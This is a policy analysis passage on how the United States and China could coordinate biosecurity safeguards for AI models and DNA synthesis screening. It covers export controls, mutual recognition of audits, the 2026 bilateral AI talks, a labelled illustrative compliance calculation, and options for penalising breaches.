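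Whether the resolution covers AI safeguards depends partly on a footnote that defines "related materials". The definition includes technology that could be used to design or produce biological weapons, if a relevant multilateral arrangement or a national control list covers it. States would therefore have a duty to control a biological AI model on such a list. In 2016 the Council also encouraged countries to control access to information and intangible transfers of technology, which could include sending model weights over the internet.

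The resolution does not easily apply to ordinary chatbots. Its ban on assistance clearly covers someone who knowingly uses a chatbot to help a terrorist, but it is much harder to argue that a company assists terrorists by releasing a chatbot with weak filters. The word "appropriate" also gives each government room to decide what its laws need. If the United States claimed that the resolution required China to test its models, China could disagree, and the committee could not settle the dispute.

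A more realistic first step would be for governments to describe their AI safeguards in their reports to the committee, which they could do without a new resolution. The committee could later add a line on AI to its table if all 15 members agreed. The new line would show which countries had laws on the subject, but not whether they enforced them.

### Export controls and the Australia Group

Governments already coordinate their national export controls against biological weapons without a treaty. In 1985, after Iraq had used imported materials to make chemical weapons, exporting countries formed the Australia Group to align their controls. Its members are now the EU and 42 countries, including the United States and India but not China or Russia. Members agree on lists of germs, chemicals and equipment that need an export licence. Each member carries out this political commitment through its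 own law and decides for itself whether to grant a licence.

The lists already include some software. In 2021 members agreed to control software that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequences using certain DNA synthesis machines. They could follow this precedent and list biological models that design dangerous viruses, but they would first have to agree on which models could do so.

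The Australia Group's export controls do not cover technology in the public domain, which leaves a large gap for open models. A developer might need a licence to send a model privately to one foreign laboratory but not to publish it for everyone. The United States included a similar exception in a January 2025 rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The next administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

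China has its own export controls on biological agents and equipment, so it could adopt a matching entry for AI models without joining the Australia Group. But it might not want to copy a list it had no part in writing, and controls on AI models would add to the old dispute in the BWC talks over access to biological equipment.

### Turning matching laws into an international commitment

Some national duties already overlap. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical AI developer, draws mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53, so one set of company procedures could probably satisfy much of both. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code may indicate which practices will shape expectations worldwide. INHR's endorsers, some of them Chinese, asked governments to consider pre-release testing standards and capability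 thresholds, both of which the Code already contains.

The United States and China could build on this overlap as follows:

1. Each passes a law that requires developers to test certain models for the same capabilities of concern before release, and to hire an approved auditor.
2. The two governments agree on what an audit must cover and how independent the auditor must be.
3. Each examines a sample of the other country's audits, with the most sensitive secrets removed.
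4. If the audits are good enough, each accepts them as evidence that a foreign developer has met its own rules.
5. Either government can stop accepting them if the other changes its law or its auditors do poor work.

The developers' duties would come from national law, so the governments would only need to agree to recognise each other's audits. The EU and the United States have had a similar agreement for drug factories since 2017, which lets each rely on the other's inspections instead of sending its own staff. The US Food and Drug Administration first assessed each EU member's inspectorate, and finished in 2019. But the EU and the United States were allies with similar standards.

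Financial auditing is a better test of whether rivals could do this. For years China kept American regulators from inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly to protect state secrets. In 2020 Congress passed a law that threatened to ban trading in those companies' shares. The two countries reached a deal in August 2022, and American inspectors went to Hong Kong to examine audit files. They found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they reviewed at two large firms. China opened sensitive files when its companies faced a trading ban, and the results show why each side should check a sample of the other's audits before trusting them.

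Requiring audits for access to the US market would not work on every AI developer. A Chinese company that wants American customers might accept an audit, but one that releases its model openly could reach American users without entering the US market. The parties would therefore also need to require audits of open releases by developers in their own countries.

Military exemptions would also make commitments harder to verify. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the United States and China would surely insist on a similar exception. As with inspections of hosted models, each government would have to show that private users could not access the exempt systems.

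Even with identical laws, regulators would differ in their powers and in how much other governments trusted them. The European Commission can demand a model's weights, whereas California relies mainly on what companies publish or report. Chinese regulators have wide powers, but a foreign government would doubt that they or a Chinese auditor could expose a failure the Chinese government wanted to hide. If governments treated all audits as equal, a developer could choose the most lenient auditor. Governments could reduce this risk by recognising individual auditors whose work they had checked, instead of accepting every audit from a country.

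Regulators also need enough staff to use their legal powers. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They warned that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI.

A later government could also repeal the law. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had set a reporting threshold for biological models. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so he would struggle to assure China that California's law will last. The EU also amended its AI Act in July 2026, postponing the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

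A treaty would not remove the danger that a government later weakens its laws, since governments can withdraw from treaties, as the United States did from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. In an agreement on audits, governments could promise a year's notice before weakening their laws, which would give the other parties time to respond. Foreign governments would normally hear of a repeal anyway, because legislatures act in public, but they would find it much harder to notice that a regulator had stopped enforcing a law. The parties would therefore need regular reports on how many audits each regulator had reviewed and what it had done about any failures.

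## US–China talks, incentives to comply and penalties for breach

Any shared rule on audits, model tests or DNA orders would need the United States and China to agree. Their governments resumed official talks on AI in 2026. By late November they had agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, but had not published any commitment on biological safeguards.

### What the two governments have agreed

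American and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The US government said afterwards that it had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese government said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says that the United States sent technical experts but China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

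Presidents Trump and Xi returned to the subject at their Beijing summit in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors". China's Foreign Ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI but did not repeat that purpose. Telegraph India's summary, *White House fact sheet on Donald Trump's China visit highlights Iran deal*, covers trade, rare earths, Iran and North Korea, but not AI.

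The Washington summit in September produced firmer wording. Both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next round in November. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology and says the leaders agreed to it. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses "artificial intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

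The two governments also differ about whether to make rules. China's account of the September meeting, quoted in War on the Rocks (2026), says the countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi proposed that they discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. China is publicly more open to common rules, although Wang did not say which rules it would accept or how anyone would verify compliance.

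Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included that understanding.

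Trump then told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". This was a change, because he had previously argued that regulation would help China win the AI race. But nobody announced what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

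None of these official statements, as quoted in the press, mentions biology. The AFP news agency names bioweapons as a shared concern in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, but that is the agency's own description. But in May Bessent expressed concern about non-state actors, a concern the Track II experts share, and before Shenzhen he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could include biological tests. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they also have tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle.

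### What the incident channel could do

The dialogue and the channel have no means of verification or enforcement. War on the Rocks classes them as confidence-building measures and compares them with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States used the hotline during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. Washington and Moscow later added centres for exchanging messages about nuclear risks and, from 2013, cyber incidents. President Barack Obama used this system in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

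A channel for AI could work in a similar way. For example, if an American company found that a banned user had moved to a Chinese model, US officials could warn their Chinese counterparts without publishing the user's name. INHR's endorsers have recommended that governments name an official contact point for AI and biology, and the channel could provide one. The two governments would first have to define an "incident" and decide who answers at each end. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The definition would also need to explicitly include suspicious DNA orders and failed biological filters.

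Governments can easily abandon confidence-building agreements. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under one such European agreement, the Vienna Document. A government's refusal to answer can still be a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that the government has broken a promise.

### Contingent and demonstrated cooperation

ChinaTalk distinguishes two ways rivals can cooperate. In contingent cooperation, each side limits itself only because the other does. If one country secretly keeps missiles that both promised to destroy, the honest country ends up weaker, so each needs to know that the other complies. In demonstrated cooperation, each side does something it already wants to do and shows the other evidence of it. Cheating by one country then weakens the other only slightly, if at all.

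Suppose cheating is worth 10 to a government and exposure would do it 40 worth of harm, in whatever units it uses to compare money, security and reputation. If p is the chance of exposure, the government gains 10 − 40p on average by cheating. It does better by complying when this is negative, so checks must have a more than 25% chance of exposing cheating. If exposure also takes away the original gain, the threshold falls to 20%.

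These numbers are invented, and "exposure" here includes the penalty. If other governments imposed the penalty for only half the breaches they detected, the expected loss from detection would fall from 40 to 20, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 50% to deter cheating. If they imposed it for only one in five, the expected loss would be 8. Cheating would then be worthwhile even if inspectors caught every breach, because the gain of 10 would exceed that loss.

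False accusations also weaken the incentive to comply. If an honest government had a 5% chance of suffering the same penalty by mistake, it would lose 2 on average. Inspectors would then need a better than 30% chance of catching a cheat to make compliance worthwhile. A very sensitive test that often accuses innocent parties may therefore encourage compliance less than a weaker test that rarely accuses them.

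The gain from cheating makes the biggest difference between the commitments that the United States and China might consider:

| Commitment | Invented gain from cheating | Chance of exposure needed if exposure costs 40 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require suppliers to screen DNA orders | 0 | None | Making a country's own suppliers comply |
| Restrict the release of dangerous AI models | 10 | More than 25% | Agreeing on the restriction |
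| Have no biological weapons programme | 30 | More than 75% | Finding secret laboratories |

### Applying the calculation

Synthesis screening comes closest to demonstrated cooperation because a government gains almost nothing by letting its suppliers sell dangerous DNA to terrorists. A government that only pretended to screen would mostly endanger its own people. ChinaTalk puts the cost of COVID-19 to the US economy at roughly $26 billion a day at its peak. It also argues that screening would not give either country's biotechnology industry an advantage, since ordering DNA takes days while developing a drug takes years.

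Still, a gain of exactly zero is an oversimplification. A government has to pay for regulators and annoy some of its companies, while other countries receive part of the benefit. Neither the United States nor China yet requires every supplier to screen, though doing so would serve both countries' interests. Demonstrated cooperation can give them a common standard and some political encouragement, but it can't make a reluctant legislature act.

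Suppliers also have different incentives from their governments. Suppose a company saves $100,000 a year by not screening orders. S. 3741, the Senate's screening bill, would cap civil penalties for companies at $750,000. At that maximum, the company would still save money on average by not screening unless its chance of being penalized exceeded about 13% a year. The threat of losing customers would lower this threshold. So even if the two governments had no reason to deceive each other, each would still need test orders to make sure its own suppliers screen, and could then show the results to the other.

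Restrictions on releasing models are harder to agree on because a country would give up more by accepting them. MacCarthy and Schonander say that almost all of China's models are open source and that Beijing wants them built into technology at home and abroad. An American developer could also lose customers if it had to delay a release while a Chinese competitor went ahead. Each government would want to know that the other was enforcing the same limits.

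Detecting a breach may be the easier part of enforcement, at least for open models. A developer gains little from releasing a model that nobody can find, and once people can download it, foreign testers can check whether the developer was honest in its safety report. The chance of exposure could easily exceed 25%. Breaches of restrictions on hosted models are harder to detect, because a company can switch off a filter for selected customers without outsiders seeing any change.

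Contingent cooperation is most demanding when it has to deter state weapons programmes. A government that secretly wants biological weapons presumably expects a large military benefit, and the Soviet programme showed that a government may accept great risks to get one. In this calculation, even certain exposure would not deter a government that valued the weapons at more than 40. Suspicion can increase the temptation, because a government that believes its rival has such weapons may think it needs them too.

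A country can publish a screening law and show that its suppliers pass tests with mock orders, but it can't show in the same way that it has no secret laboratory. An agreement covering both would tie screening, which is fairly easy to verify, to a commitment that is very hard to verify. ChinaTalk therefore advises against taking screening to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) or the World Health Organization (WHO), and proposes that Washington and Beijing begin with a minimal common standard and annual totals.

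An arrangement between two countries would not cover suppliers in a third. Catching orders split between American and Chinese suppliers would also require shared information, and ChinaTalk accepts that this may eventually require more contingent cooperation.

### How far the talks should go

MacCarthy and Schonander want to limit the official dialogue to exchanging technical practice for now. Specialists from government agencies would meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks, including the risk that models help with biological weapons. Neither side would adopt a safeguard in return for a concession. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose making a treaty or even shared norms the goal, although they say red lines might become part of the dialogue after the two sides gradually build trust.

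Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment also favours parallel action by each country. He expects the most important measures to be domestic, perhaps with some "light touch coordination", according to ChinaTalk. This approach suits synthesis screening, because the United States could pass its law and China could write its own without waiting for a joint text.

Two other analysts want more from these negotiations. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, thinks the talks should aim for safety agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development somewhat and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, does not expect arms control but thinks the two governments could set up a crisis mechanism and define red lines, including for biosecurity and use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote both men, think this is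 too ambitious for the next phase.

The four positions overlap. McGuire and the two sceptics, for example, all want to keep export controls out of the safety talks. The positions differ mainly on whether the governments need to build trust before they accept limits, or can build it by agreeing on limits and keeping them.

The Geneva meeting supports starting with technical exchange, since officials who could not stay on the subject were unlikely to agree on limits. But exchanging good practice creates no obligations, so neither government can accuse the other of a breach. War on the Rocks also warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself. A biosecurity red line would at least define a breach in advance if it named an observable act, such as releasing a model above an agreed threshold without first testing its safeguards.

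McGuire's proposal would need much more verification, because limits on a country's AI capabilities affect its economic and military power. Synthesis screening avoids that problem because it doesn't weaken either country's AI models. The governments could therefore begin with Sheehan's parallel laws for DNA suppliers while their experts worked on a red line for models. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices is close to what MacCarthy and Schonander propose, but Trump's "joint guardrails" could mean almost any of these options.

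### Obstacles in Washington and Beijing

Chip controls are the most immediate source of conflict. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The dispute did not stop the leaders from discussing AI, and both described the talks warmly. But it could still make an agreement harder to keep if either government used safety talks to bargain over chips.

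Many Chinese commentators see American safety proposals as part of the same contest. Asia Times (2026) reported that, before the September summit, state media and commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They also predicted tighter controls. State media are a poor guide to what officials privately believe, but American policy gives the suspicion some support. Bessent said that US companies needed to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. MacCarthy and Schonander think that if Washington used the talks to press China to give up open models, Beijing would see it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

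A rule limited to new biological AI models for designing or modifying human viruses would be easier to defend in Beijing. China could reasonably ask the United States to adopt it at home first, because the rule would burden American companies too.

American reluctance comes largely from the president. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA. He might accept a common screening standard carried out through US law, but probably not an international inspectorate. The politics could also change before any agreement took effect. Trump told Xi there would be no problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", but he has only two years left in office, and an arrangement that depends on their friendship might not outlast his term.

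Better relations might not solve the problem of secrecy about outbreaks. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, Chinese officials concealed the number of cases in Beijing until the government dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group on the origins of COVID-19 said China had still not provided early genetic sequences and laboratory information that the WHO had requested. ChinaTalk expects the same secrecy to make Beijing reluctant to discuss suspicious DNA orders, so it suggests letting each country deal with flagged customers privately at first.

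That would make an agreement easier to sign but less useful in an emergency. The United States could not learn from totals for screened orders that a dangerous order had left a Chinese supplier the previous day. Governments could send such warnings through the incident channel if they stood to lose much less by reporting a failure than by hiding one. In the invented units, suppose a government would lose 2 if it reported a supplier's mistake within 48 hours, but still lose 40 if it hid the mistake and was exposed. It would expect to lose less by reporting whenever the chance of exposure was above 5%. An agreement could encourage reporting by exempting the government from penalties when it gave prompt warning, while still requiring the supplier to correct the problem.

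### What could follow a proven breach

The first response to a breach should depend on who committed it. Suppose a Chinese supplier agrees to fill three authorised test orders that it should have questioned. The United States could report the failures through the incident channel and ask China to investigate. If China made the supplier fix its screening and pass new tests, the commitment would have worked despite the breach. The breach would be much more serious if Chinese officials had told the supplier to ignore the rules or had falsified its test results.

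If China did nothing, the United States could remove that supplier from the list of certified companies, which would stop federally funded laboratories from buying from it. This penalty would fall on the company that broke the rule, Washington could impose it without persuading other governments, and the company could end it by passing another test. But it would have little effect on a supplier with no American customers.

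Restricting access to AI models is less promising. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable from public use. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the government later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. The United States can evidently cut off access quickly, but it can't threaten to cut China off from a model that China already isn't allowed to use.

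Chip controls have the same problem. In the compliance calculation, the penalty for being caught is how much worse others treat a cheat than a country that complies. If China expects the United States to tighten chip controls whatever it does, those controls give it no reason to keep a biosecurity commitment. The United States could create an incentive by offering access to chips and withdrawing it after a breach, but that would bring export controls into the talks, and most of the analysts want to keep them out.

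Sanctions could be broader, for example by freezing a company's assets or barring others from dealing with it, but they would also be more likely to turn a company's breach into a dispute between governments. When the US Treasury sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil, Beijing ordered companies not to comply, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). If a Chinese DNA company were in the same position, the US could punish it for trading and China could punish it for refusing to. China could also retaliate by restricting minerals that American industry needs.

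A 1991 American law requires sanctions against governments that use biological or chemical weapons. The United States applied it to Russia in 2018 after the nerve agent attack in Britain. But the law concerns weapons, so a company's weak filter or failure to catch a dangerous DNA order would not trigger it. An agreement on safeguards would need its own, smaller penalties, preferably accepted by both countries beforehand.

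The traditional response to a breach of an arms control agreement is reciprocal withdrawal, so if one country builds banned missiles, the other can stop limiting its own. This makes little sense for screening, because the United States would endanger Americans by telling its suppliers to stop checking orders. It could instead suspend exchanges of technical information or stop recognizing Chinese audits. Withdrawal would be a more credible threat for limits on releasing models, since American companies might welcome the freedom to release theirs, but it could also lead to the release of a second dangerous model.

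If the United States or China had evidence that the other was using AI in a biological weapons programme, its last resort would probably be a complaint to the UN Security Council under the BWC. But both countries are permanent members of the Council, so the accused could veto an investigation or sanctions. Since 2022, the UN General Assembly has been supposed to meet within 10 working days of any veto to debate it. The accused country would then have to explain itself in public or leave the accusation unanswered, but the General Assembly could not impose binding sanctions.
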